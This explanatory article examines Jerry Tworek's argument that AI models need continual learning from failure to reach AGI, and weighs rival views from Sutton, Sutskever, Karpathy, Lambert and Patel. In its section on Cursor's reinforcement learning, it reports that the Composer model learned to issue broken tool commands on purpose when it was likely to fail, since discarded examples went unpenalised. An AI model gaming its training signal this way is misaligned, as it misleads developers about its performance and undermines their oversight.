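# Jerry Tworek's argument that AI models must learn from failure to reach AGI

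## What Tworek said, and how today's models learn

Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, argues that current AI models have no good way to update what they know when they fail. He made the argument in an episode of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* released on 29 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he would not call models AGI until they can work through difficulties and get themselves unstuck. Definitions of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, differ, but it roughly means AI as capable as people across most mental work.

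Tworek, a former quantitative trader, joined OpenAI in 2019. The first project listed on *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* is a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, and programming projects soon follow. He trained the model behind GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and was a main contributor to Codex, OpenAI's first models for writing programs. He then led the team that trained o1 (September 2024), a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released its successor, o3, in April 2025 and a coding agent built on o3, also called Codex, a month later. By the time he left, Tworek was running the company's reasoning models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, reports that his research plans no longer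 fitted OpenAI's priorities.

He has since founded a company, Core Automation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company's aim as developing new learning algorithms that go beyond the two main training methods now in use. In August, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing in which the company sought up to $500 million. Tworek helped build the methods he criticises and is now raising money to replace them.

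Tworek thinks models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities. In another interview that January, he called it one of the last building blocks before AGI, which he still expected by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what a failure can already change in a model, which varies with the stage of the model's life.

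### From random numbers to a released model

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learns in training. They start out random. In pre-training, the first stage, the model goes through very large amounts of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely next time. In a narrow sense, pre-training is almost entirely learning from failure, but the failures at this stage are wrong guesses about text somebody else wrote, rather than failed attempts to carry out a task.

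Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is a useful example because Cursor has described most of how it was trained. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started with an existing model, Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time. They continued its pre-training on mostly code. To test whether this extra pre-training helps later, they gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of it, then put each copy through the same next stage of training. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward in that stage.

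That next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model can fail in the ordinary sense. It gets a coding problem and a sealed-off computer to work on. It reads files, runs commands, edits code, and receives a score for the result. Cursor has the model attempt each problem several times, then changes the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

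"Better" here means better than the group's average. Suppose the model makes ten attempts to fix a bug, and each attempt scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If two succeed, the average is 0.2, so each success is 0.8 above average and each failure is 0.2 below. These differences determine the direction and strength of the update. If all ten fail, the average is 0 and every score equals it, so the update is zero.

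Composer's actual reward also counts brevity and coding style, so even a group of ten failures would move the weights a little, though for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the bug. Cursor's team found a similar problem with dividing the differences in reward by their spread within the group, as many developers do. When every attempt is equally correct, this step hugely magnifies trivial differences in behaviour, so the team dropped it. The team also never trains on the same prompt twice, so the model does not get another chance at a bug that the whole group failed to fix. Even in the training stage built for trial and error, a model learns from its failures mainly by contrast with its successes.

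Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model. Some think it mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach on a lucky try. If so, the average score should rise during training while the best of several attempts stays flat. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows both rising on problems left out of the model's training. RL seems to have helped this model, at least, solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

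A model's weights freeze when it is released. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job, or that it failed, has no effect on its weights. This protects the model. If every conversation changed it, malicious users could train it into bad behaviour, and well-meaning ones might gradually erase what it learned before (researchers call this catastrophic forgetting). Freezing also keeps the model the same as the one its developer tested. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, notes that most developers put out a new model only every few months, as a named release. Until then, any lesson from a user's failed session has to be stored outside the weights.

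### One bug, from the first attempt to the next version

Cursor tests its models on bugs from its own engineers' work. In one example, a program tries to run a scoring job up to three times. The second and third tries succeed, but the program still ends with a message that it failed after three attempts. An engineer pastes in the relevant code and logs and asks the assistant to fix the bug.

The code looks correct, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. The bug is in esbuild, a tool that translates newer code into a form that older systems can run. Version 0.20.2 mistranslates one line, so the error from an early try never clears, and the program raises it again after a later try has succeeded. Suppose the assistant misses this, rewrites the error handling in the retry loop, runs the program, and gets the same message.

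At that moment the weights are what they were before. What has changed is the context, the text that the model can read while it produces an answer, including its own earlier steps. Cursor's report gives a formula for how the model picks its next action. In simpler notation, the probability of an action *a* is

$$P_\theta(a \mid x, h)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the task and instructions, and *h* for the history of the session, which includes every action so far and its result. A failed fix makes *h* longer but does not change *θ*. This can be enough, because with the failed edit and the unchanged message both in its context, the model may give up on the loop and look at the translated code instead. Using information in the context this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

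A long debugging session can fill the model's context. When that happens, Composer 2 summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. If the summary records that rewriting the error handling made no difference, the model can still use that information. If it records only that work on the retry loop is under way, the model may well make the same edit again. Cursor applies the reward at the end of a task to the summaries as well as the actions, which makes the model less likely to leave out something vital. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors than a separate instruction to condense the context, and used far fewer tokens. The training improves the model's general summarising skill, which is stored in its weights, but the summary is the only place it keeps what happened with this particular bug.

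The next morning the engineer opens a new session and pastes in the same complaint. By default, only the edited files remain from the day before, though a model that reads them could work out that someone has changed the retry loop. A product can add external memory by saving notes or files and reading them back into the context later. According to Transformer, when the chatbot Claude appears to remember a user, it is drawing on a separate database that it consults much like an attached file. If someone has saved a note that esbuild 0.20.2 mishandles this kind of line, the assistant can go straight to the cause. Without the note, the frozen model is as likely to start with the retry loop as it was the day before.

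The last way for the failure to count is retraining, and Cursor is unusual in this respect. It first tried frequent updates on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple scheme in which a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so showing nothing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.25. Producing each new version and collecting the data for the next took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Some of that improvement surely comes from better judgement about when to suggest nothing, which is useful but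 far from solving a problem that the model could not solve before.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer itself. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company gathers billions of tokens of users' interactions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

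This is an exception to models staying fixed for months, but it helps the engineer with the esbuild bug less than one might hope. An annoyed reply marks the attempt as bad but does not contain the correct diagnosis. The signal is also so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to make progress, so a single session has almost no effect. What the model learns from a failure depends on how people score it. At first Cursor threw out any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Training then pushed Composer towards issuing broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. The developers had to notice this and start counting broken commands as failures.

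A full new version can take in more. Its developer might add text about the esbuild fault to the pre-training data, or put similar bugs among the RL problems, and the next model could then recognise the fault without a note, for every user at once. Composer 2 itself began as someone else's finished model, so Transformer overstates the work involved when it describes such an update as retraining on all the old material plus the new. Still, people decide which failures go into the next round and when it takes place, without any input from the model that failed.

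### Three things that pass for learning from failure

People use the phrase "learning from failure" for at least three different things, and the esbuild bug can keep them apart.

One is trying again. A model picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt from the same starting point can turn out differently. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, which is useful when a test can identify the attempt that worked. Retrying makes the system as a whole more likely to produce an answer, but the model learns nothing from it. The eleventh attempt has the same 10% chance as the first, and if *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help.

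Adapting within the context goes further, because a record of one failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, or less likely if the model builds on its own wrong diagnosis. The effect lasts as long as the text does, and a saved note can extend it to later sessions. Whether such notes can replace learning is one of the main points on which Tworek's critics disagree with him.

For Tworek's claim, lasting change means a change to the model's weights, so that the model would handle the esbuild fault correctly with nothing about it in the context. Continual learning also requires the model to keep accumulating such changes from experience without losing its older abilities. Cursor's five-hour cycle produces lasting change, but it relies on a company's staff and systems to turn a failure into an update.

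Tworek asks for slightly different things in his two statements. When he says that models lack a good mechanism for updating their "internal knowledge", he seems to mean the weights. But a model with frozen weights could in principle get unstuck on a problem by reading its own failed attempts and trying something else.

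## Tworek's argument, step by step

Tworek never set out his argument formally. He made its points at different moments in an hour-long conversation, and in order they come to something like this:

1. Training makes a model better at whatever the training targets. (empirical)
2. Models do less well on tasks unlike those in their training. (empirical)
3. A model that fails has no good way to update what it knows. (empirical)
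4. Intelligence works at a problem until it solves it. (about the meaning of the word)
5. So a system that cannot do this is not AGI. (the conclusion, which depends on the meaning of AGI)

Experiments could show that any of the first three is false. The fourth concerns what "intelligence" ought to mean, which no experiment can settle, and the conclusion follows only if AGI has to be intelligent in Tworek's sense. He seems aware of this. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a set of unofficial notes on the episode, he regards definitions of AGI as personal and accepts that models which solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems might already qualify under some of them.

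To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, Tworek also needs the unstated assumption that a system can't overcome a difficulty without updating what it knows.

How plausible that assumption is depends on whether "knows" covers only a model's weights or also its context. If it covers only the weights, premise 3 is true of almost every released model, but the assumption is doubtful because a frozen model can also use its context. Including the context makes the assumption hard to deny but premise 3 doubtful. The Decoder quotes Tworek's full phrase as "its beliefs and its internal knowledge", and "beliefs" might include what a model has just read.

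The most defensible version probably takes the broad meaning and emphasizes the word "good". In this version, models carry something forward from a failure, but too little to get past hard obstacles. That is a claim about degree, so one example of a model recovering or staying stuck wouldn't settle it.

### Who gets hopeless

The best-known line from the episode is "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly." Tworek calls the models "they", so "you" probably means the person using them. Stellar Moments follows the usual reading and attributes the hopelessness to the models, but the notes go on to describe pasting in error messages, offering encouragement and trying different prompts, which are all things a user does. People use "you" loosely in conversation, so Tworek may still have meant the models.

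Tworek may have meant that the models stop making progress or stop trying, or that the user feels hopeless when their help doesn't work. A user's hopelessness is fairly weak evidence about models, because people give up at different points, and some presumably stop one message before the one that would have worked. But the second reading also makes the complaint harsher. Tworek's standard for AGI is that a model should get itself unstuck, and the models he describes stay stuck even while someone corrects them.

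His other wording is also milder than the retellings. He said there "isn't a very good mechanism" for updating after failure, but in Stellar Moments this becomes no mechanism at all. He said "I don't think I would call it AGI", but the title of the notes states that static models will never be AGI. According to the notes, he also claimed that a model either solves a problem on its first approach or doesn't solve it. If he did say that, a single case of a model changing its approach and succeeding would prove him wrong.

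### Getting what you train for

Tworek is most confident about premise 1. According to Stellar Moments, he sees "basically no limits" to how much a model can improve at its training objective, whether that is predicting text or completing tasks. If developers care about a skill, they run RL on it and the model gets good at it. A model can also improve at its objective in ways developers didn't intend. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to issue broken commands because the scoring didn't penalize them.

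Tworek himself adds a necessary qualification to the premise. RL requires a signal of how well the model did. A test can check a program in seconds, but a writer may wait years to find out whether a book was any good, and a founder may need five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was wise or just lucky. Continual learning wouldn't remove this difficulty, because a model that changed its weights after every failure would still need a signal that it had failed.

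Tworek is less sure about premise 2. Asked how models perform outside their training, he answers "probably not that great" and sees two possible explanations. The field may still be early in its use of RL, in which case models will generalise better as developers scale it up. Or developers may need a fundamentally different method. He leans towards the second, but treats the choice largely as a matter of efficiency. Labs already find out what their last model was bad at, add data aimed at those weaknesses, and release a better model about every quarter. He calls this loop "really powerful" but slow, and wonders whether another method could achieve more with less data.

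Tworek argues that with today's methods, people have to notice each of a model's weaknesses and fix it, which takes a lot of data and several months. He doesn't claim that these methods can never teach a model a new task. A critic could reply that they can still lead to AGI, only slowly.

Premise 1 also supports an objection to the whole argument. Getting unstuck looks like a skill. It involves noticing that an approach has failed, working out why, and choosing a different one. If training improves whatever it targets, developers could train this skill by giving models problems where the obvious approach fails and rewarding them for recovering. The models would then be better at getting unstuck even if their weights were still frozen at release, as they are now.

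Tworek could answer with premise 2 that a model trained this way might learn to recover only from the kinds of failure it met in training. That may be right, but checking one's assumptions after a failure is useful in far more situations than knowing about a fault in esbuild. It would therefore probably carry over further, though neither premise establishes how far.

Some of Tworek's own ideas suggest he takes this possibility seriously. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), notes on his interview a week earlier with the podcast *Core Memory*, reports that he favours video games for training because a player has to act, see what happens and change strategy. In the later episode he described a surgeon who relies on experience to go against established practice, does something nobody has done before, and succeeds. He thinks models could eventually do this too, given enough time and enough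 chances to try, but he doesn't know how long it would take with today's architectures.

### Ten tries at a hard problem

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what learning from failure would add to simply trying again. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first attempt at a problem succeeds, $p_2$ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts is

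$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

Suppose one system has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It solves the problem within ten attempts 18% of the time. A second system also starts at 2% but learns enough from each failure to add two percentage points, so its tenth attempt has a 20% chance. It succeeds within ten attempts 69% of the time. The first system, which only retries, would need 59 attempts to do as well.

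Failures can also make things worse. In the last column below, each one halves the chance that the next attempt will work.

| Attempts allowed | Chance stays at 2% | Each failure adds two points | Each failure halves the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 69% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% | 4% |

All three systems would score the same on a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem. The system in the last column comes closest to what Tworek describes, since its chance of success never reaches 4% however long the user keeps going. Real problems won't follow such neat patterns. For example, a programmer may learn nothing from six failed fixes and then see the cause in the seventh error message.

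The example also suggests a more reasonable reading of premise 4, which is that failures should tend to make later attempts more likely to succeed, as in the third column. People often meet that standard, though not always. Tworek says "Intelligence always finds a way", but if AGI had to solve everything it attempted, no human would count as generally intelligent. People often abandon problems, and some mathematicians have spent most of their careers on a question without answering it.

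A frozen model that used its context to climb from a 2% to a 20% chance of success would do as well on the current problem as one that changed its weights. But if a similar problem turned up the following week in a new session, a frozen model with no notes would start again at 2%. A system that had kept the lesson might start at 20%, and its first attempt would be slightly more likely to succeed than ten attempts at 2% combined. This seems a better reason to want lasting learning than Tworek's, which is about getting past the problem at hand.

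### Why Tworek calls training fragile

Tworek thinks developers can't simply leave training switched on after release, because training is a "fundamentally fragile process". According to Stellar Moments, he says that keeping a model "on the rails" takes enormous effort, and that without that effort the training "explodes" and doesn't produce a good model.

A model with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show how training can explode. Suppose the best value for *w* is 0 and the error is $w^2/2$. The slope of the error is then *w*, and each update moves the weight against the slope by a step size *η*:

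$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\eta w=(1-\eta)w$$

If *w* starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and settles towards 0. If the step size is 2.5, it goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. Each update points in the right direction but overshoots by more than the last. A large model has billions of weights or more that affect one another, and the largest step size that keeps training stable depends partly on the data. Training that has run smoothly for weeks can therefore still go wrong. Engineers watch for this and can go back to a saved copy of the model.

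Tworek says human learning is robust and steadies itself. He calls it "anti-fragile", a word for things that gain from shocks instead of merely surviving them. He says models fairly often start talking gibberish after taking in new information, and he finds it remarkable how rarely people do.

A model frozen at release is subject to this fragility only in the lab, but one that learned on the job would be subject to it all the time. Tworek therefore thinks continual learning needs a robust learning process, and he doesn't expect running today's training more often to achieve continual learning.

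His comparison with people is informal. He doesn't say how often people or models break down, and human learning can also go badly wrong, as when one bite leaves someone with a lasting fear of dogs. But people very rarely lose the ability to speak because they learned something new, and a model would need that kind of stability.

The Decoder connects Tworek's remarks with work by Apple researchers, who reported a "reasoning collapse" in models given problems unlike those in their training. Because those models had already finished training, the finding has little to do with whether training is stable. If anything, it supports his claim that models generalise poorly.

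### Why the large labs have not solved it

Tworek suspects that continual learning remains unsolved because it takes research at a scale only a handful of labs can afford, and those labs have been "busy doing other things", mainly getting more out of the kind of RL that already works.

He attributes this to competition. Customers can switch models at any time, so every lab needs the best model at the lowest price. A lab that spends heavily on an untested idea may fall behind while it waits for results. He compares the labs' models to commercial airplanes, which all look alike because their makers face the same economics.

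In the Core Memory interview, he also described pressures inside the companies, where each team's fixed area of responsibility makes it hard to do research that cuts across teams. According to The Decoder, he also thinks pay in the industry is now so high that researchers would rather pursue short-term wins than risk their jobs on projects that are unlikely to succeed. *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), the podcast's description of the episode, reports that he found high-risk work increasingly hard to do at OpenAI and thinks the large AI companies as a whole have become conservative.

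Tworek spent years at OpenAI, so his account of how a large lab chooses its projects deserves some weight. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the problem remains unsolved. A model that learned on the job would presumably attract customers, which gives competing labs a reason to build one. They may have tried and found it too hard, or decided that notes and longer contexts were good enough for now. The fragility of training, which Tworek himself points out, would hold back even a very adventurous lab.

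If his explanation is right and only a few labs can work at the necessary scale, his own startup begins at a serious disadvantage, however willing it is to take risks. That is presumably why he wants to raise so much money.

### From scaling RL to AGI by 2029

Tworek used to think that his own method, reinforcement learning (RL), would be enough to reach AGI. According to Stellar Moments, about a year and a half before the Core Memory interview published on 22 January 2026, he was certain that "scaling RL to the max equals AGI". In his view, earlier RL systems, which had learned games such as Go and Dota 2 from scratch, never got beyond reflexes because they had no knowledge of the world. Pre-training supplied that knowledge, and RL could then build skills on top of it.

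By January he had changed his mind. The Decoder reports that scaled-up RL had turned out less powerful than he expected, and that he had added continual learning and multimodal perception (the ability to take in images, sound and other kinds of input as well as text) to his requirements for AGI. He explained that some problems become visible only once you reach the next stage. By this account, he changed his view after seeing what the reasoning models could and couldn't do, which counts somewhat in favour of the new one.

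He named two research aims in that interview, new architectures and continual learning. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture. Tworek objects that a transformer does the same number of processing steps for every token, however hard it is to get right. Reasoning models such as o1 partly get around this by writing more tokens when a problem is hard. He would prefer a system that could vary its computation directly.

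Tworek begins his case for continual learning by observing that people have no separate learning mode. He thinks models' abilities will stay limited as long as they have a separate mode for learning. The two aims may turn out to be one project, because a model that learns while it works would probably need a different design from one whose weights stay fixed during use.

Stellar Moments gives Tworek's range for AGI as 2026 to 2029, but also reports him saying that people who predict AGI within two years are extrapolating from a curve that is about to flatten. The early end of the range is hard to reconcile with that remark, so 2029 is the safer date to attribute to him.

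Tworek thinks AI models need the ability to learn from mistakes to reach AGI, and he expects somebody to supply it within about three years. He doesn't think it would be enough by itself, since he also calls for multimodal perception. Headlines that describe the inability to learn from mistakes as a barrier to AGI can therefore give the wrong impression. Other prominent researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Rich Sutton, hold related views about what current models lack.

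### Core Automation

Stellar Moments praises the *Unsupervised Learning* episode on the grounds that Tworek had "no product to sell and no position to defend". He had no product, but he probably did have a position to defend. On 4 February, six days after the episode came out, Fortune (2026) reported that he had left OpenAI to found Core Automation, and counted it among new labs looking for architectures that would allow continual learning.

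Core Automation's aims closely follow Tworek's argument. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, he wants to build models that learn continuously from experience and need 100 times less data than current ones. Another startup, Flapping Airplanes, estimates that people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than today's models do. If that estimate is roughly right, models that met Core Automation's goal would still need at least 1,000 times as much data as a person. The company's long-term plans include "self-replicating factories" and eventually terraforming planets.

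Core Automation's first project is to automate its own research. According to Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026), a profile from an investment research company, researchers pick a repetitive task, such as setting up an experiment or debugging code, and give it to AI agents. People then review what worked and what didn't, and use what they find to build the next generation of the system. So for now, Core Automation, like Cursor, relies on people to turn its systems' failures into improvements. AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, an announcement of a talk he gave on automated research, quotes him as saying "there is no way to outsource your understanding."

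The Decoder, citing The Information, put his early fundraising goal at $500 million to $1 billion. According to Sacra, the first round raised $100 million and valued the company at $1 billion, and the reported investors included Nvidia and the investment firms Spark Capital and Accel. By May 2026 the company was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. The regulatory filing that Axios found in August shows that the company was seeking $500 million, which doesn't mean it had raised that amount. Axios also reports that Core Automation had hired significant talent from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs.

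In May, Core Automation had no product, no revenue and no public way to use its models. Sacra compares it with Sakana AI, a small lab with similar ideas that has already published peer-reviewed research, and finds that Core Automation still looks more like a "research skunkworks". Neither Sacra nor Axios mentions an experiment in which one of its models learned from failure after release. The investments show that some well-informed people think Tworek may be right, but they don't test any of his premises.

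He also stands to gain if people accept his argument. If frozen models can't become AGI, a company that makes models which keep learning, like his company Core Automation, is worth much more. Sacra suggests that Core Automation's customers might one day pay for a system that improves as they use it. Tworek admits he doesn't know whether future progress will come mainly from better data, which would favour labs that specialise, or from research breakthroughs that improve a model at everything at once, which is what Core Automation is betting on.

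None of this makes him wrong, and his conviction may well predate the company, since he left OpenAI over this kind of research. But parts of the argument rest largely on his word, especially his judgement of how poorly models generalise and his account of why the large labs haven't solved the problem. Those parts need support from people with no stake in Core Automation. The labs that sell frozen models also have a commercial interest in showing that longer contexts and better notes are enough.

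## What other researchers hold

Many researchers with no stake in Core Automation agree with Tworek, though some of them run companies built on similar ideas. Other capable researchers disagree, because they think that today's methods will be enough or that developers can do the learning on a model's behalf. Many on both sides have made their case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has written about the problem since 2025 and sharply revised his own forecast in November 2026.

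### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, goes further than Tworek. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning". He says that all learning is continual and that it is strange for the field to think it needs a special name.

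Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, so no agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes its equals. Every agent therefore works with rough approximations. It does best with one that suits the part of the world it is in, and has to change it when it moves to another part.

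Suppose a country has 1,000 towns and a courier can remember the street plans of only 50. If each job is in a random town, a courier who learns 50 plans before starting work and never learns another knows the way on 5% of jobs. A second courier with the same memory learns each new town on the first day there and forgets an old one to make room. If every job lasts 20 days, this courier knows the way on at least 95% of working days. Learning on the job helps even though the towns never change, because the courier can't remember all of them at once.

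Tworek's argument starts from a model that fails at a hard problem. Sutton and Javed's argument would apply even to a model that passes every test its developers can think of, because people will use it in situations the developers did not anticipate.

The hypothesis is also why they distrust synthetic data, which developers generate with programs. Sutton thinks the program will always be tiny compared with the world it imitates. Javed asks who would produce the data if the engineers at every large lab went on vacation. Before a drone could learn to navigate by echolocation from synthetic data, an expert would have to work out what the right data looked like. The drone could learn from its own flights without waiting for the expert. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed replied that their engineers find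 where the simulation differs from real roads and fix it, so people are still doing part of the learning. He accepts simulators if the agent builds its own and corrects it when it's wrong.

The hypothesis doesn't establish that the local approximation has to be in a model's weights. The first courier could buy a map, and a frozen model could read the right files. Javed accepts that some of what a model learns can stay in its context, but says the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, because everything they know about walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder to look down would presumably not have been enough. Walking is a skill they had to rebuild from the bottom, but much of what people want from a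 language model is more like knowledge of the streets, which can be written down.

In his 2025 interview with Sutton, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Patel suggested that a language model could at least be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world after it acts, and that it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematics problem often notice that their approach is wrong and start again. Sutton repeated that nothing surprises them in any meaningful sense.

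Sutton's objection is strongest against pre-training. A coding agent such as Composer has also learned from its own attempts through RL, which is close to what Sutton asks for. When Patel pointed out that models had won gold medals at the mathematics olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of axioms but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. By this standard, even an AI solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics wouldn't be evidence against his view.

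Tworek credits pre-training with the knowledge that made RL useful, and wants to add something to it. Sutton, by contrast, estimates that skilled use of language makes up about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and says that researchers who start from human knowledge have in practice always become locked into it. Javed objects less to pre-training. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says developers can do as much of it as they like, and his only big objection is that learning stops afterward. But he doubts that developers could switch an existing model to Oak Lab's algorithms. He thinks they would have to train a new one, which would learn how to learn while it acquired knowledge.

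Sutton and Javed are also more optimistic than Tworek about the technical problem. Tworek calls training fragile, while Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to have much better methods in the next couple of years. Javed agrees almost exactly with Tworek about the large labs, saying that a new approach will perform worse before it performs better and that a company with a product to sell can't accept that. Since Javed and Sutton have also founded a company on this belief, their agreement with Tworek is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement from people with no financial stake.

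### Sutskever's learner and Karpathy's list

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer reports that he also agreed with Patel about the importance of continual learning. According to StationLM's summary of the interview, he thinks agents that learn new skills as people do may be more valuable than an AGI that knows everything from the start. Developers could release such agents gradually and check how they perform in the real world.

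In Sutskever's picture, developers would release a very good learner, which would become competent at a job by doing it. The more familiar picture has them build a system that can already do most mental work before they release it. Hospitals treat new doctors much as Sutskever would treat AI. They don't expect medical school to have covered every case, and a doctor who learned nothing after graduating would worry them, however good the doctor's exam results were.

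Tworek sees learning from failure as an ability that a nearly sufficient system still lacks, while Sutskever treats it as much closer to the definition of AGI. Sutskever is also firmer about the cause, calling models' poor generalisation "very fundamental", whereas Tworek allows that more RL might help them generalise.

One of Sutskever's suggestions is to build better value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. These could help when it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was good, a difficulty that Tworek leaves open. An agent with a good value function could tell that a plan was failing long before the final result came in. But in business or politics, getting a good value function may be as hard as the original problem.

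In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, gave Patel a list of what AI agents lack. According to StationLM's *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the list includes continual learning, the ability to learn from experience, and multimodal understanding. He called these problems tractable but difficult, and expected them to take about ten years of focused work.

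Three months after Karpathy, Tworek named nearly the same missing abilities, yet he expects AGI by 2029. They disagree mainly about how fast progress will be. Karpathy is cautious partly because he saw at Tesla how far an impressive demonstration can be from a reliable product. The same may be true of agents, which also have to handle rare cases that demonstrations leave out. But he made his estimate before the rapid progress of 2026, so his list of missing abilities probably holds up better than his predicted date for AGI.

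### More context instead of new learning

The best-known argument over whether today's methods are enough began with Patel's work on his podcast. In June 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and write essays with him one passage at a time. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which he thought impressive, but it bothered him that they didn't improve. A human editor might start out worse but would get better with feedback, while a user of a language model can only keep rewriting the instructions. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said the experience had made him expect AGI later than he had before.

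Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied that August in his newsletter, *Interconnects*. He calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks Patel's tools did badly because they were given too little information. A human editor knows the show, its audience, its past successes and what the host said last week. Lambert didn't know anyone who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything ever published on *Interconnects* would come to only 500,000 tokens, which some models could already fit in their context, but Lambert had never tried giving it all to a model.

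He also thinks Patel is wrong to use human learning as the standard. Engineers stopped copying birds long ago and went on to build airliners, and he sees no more reason for AI developers to copy how people learn. He says language models reason, though differently from people, and systems built from them will also learn continually in a different way. He expected these systems to combine several models, a lot of computing power and software that finds the right context at the right moment. He borrows a question from François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, who had asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly.

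One answer to Chollet's question is that a system can adapt to a new task but lose the adaptation by the next morning. But Lambert expects memory features to make up for this loss, and if the system retrieves the right notes at the right time, a user may not notice that the adaptation was lost.

Lambert predicted better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. In November 2026 Patel was still complaining that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but that is one user's verdict on one job, and it came before the year in which Lambert expected rapid adaptation. Lambert also conceded in 2025 that this kind of continual learning might not produce the raw intelligence and autonomy that people call superintelligence. He kept to that position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), where he predicts that models will be superhuman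 at engineering large computing systems within a few years but doesn't think this will make them "dramatically different in nature".

Patel has since made the case for long context more fully than most of its supporters. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 post for Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes what he takes to be the large labs' bet. They train models by RL on millions of tasks with checkable results, hoping the models acquire a general ability to get unstuck and keep working for weeks through errors and ambiguity. This training is inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model's context could hold those six months, none of the lessons from the job would need to go back into its weights.

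The amount of context needed depends on what the model has to process. Patel notes that an hour of video uses around a million tokens. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, so a video record of it would take about a billion tokens, 2,000 times Lambert's estimate for his whole newsletter. Long context looks like a realistic answer for a job that consists mostly of documents, but much less so for one that someone learns by watching and doing.

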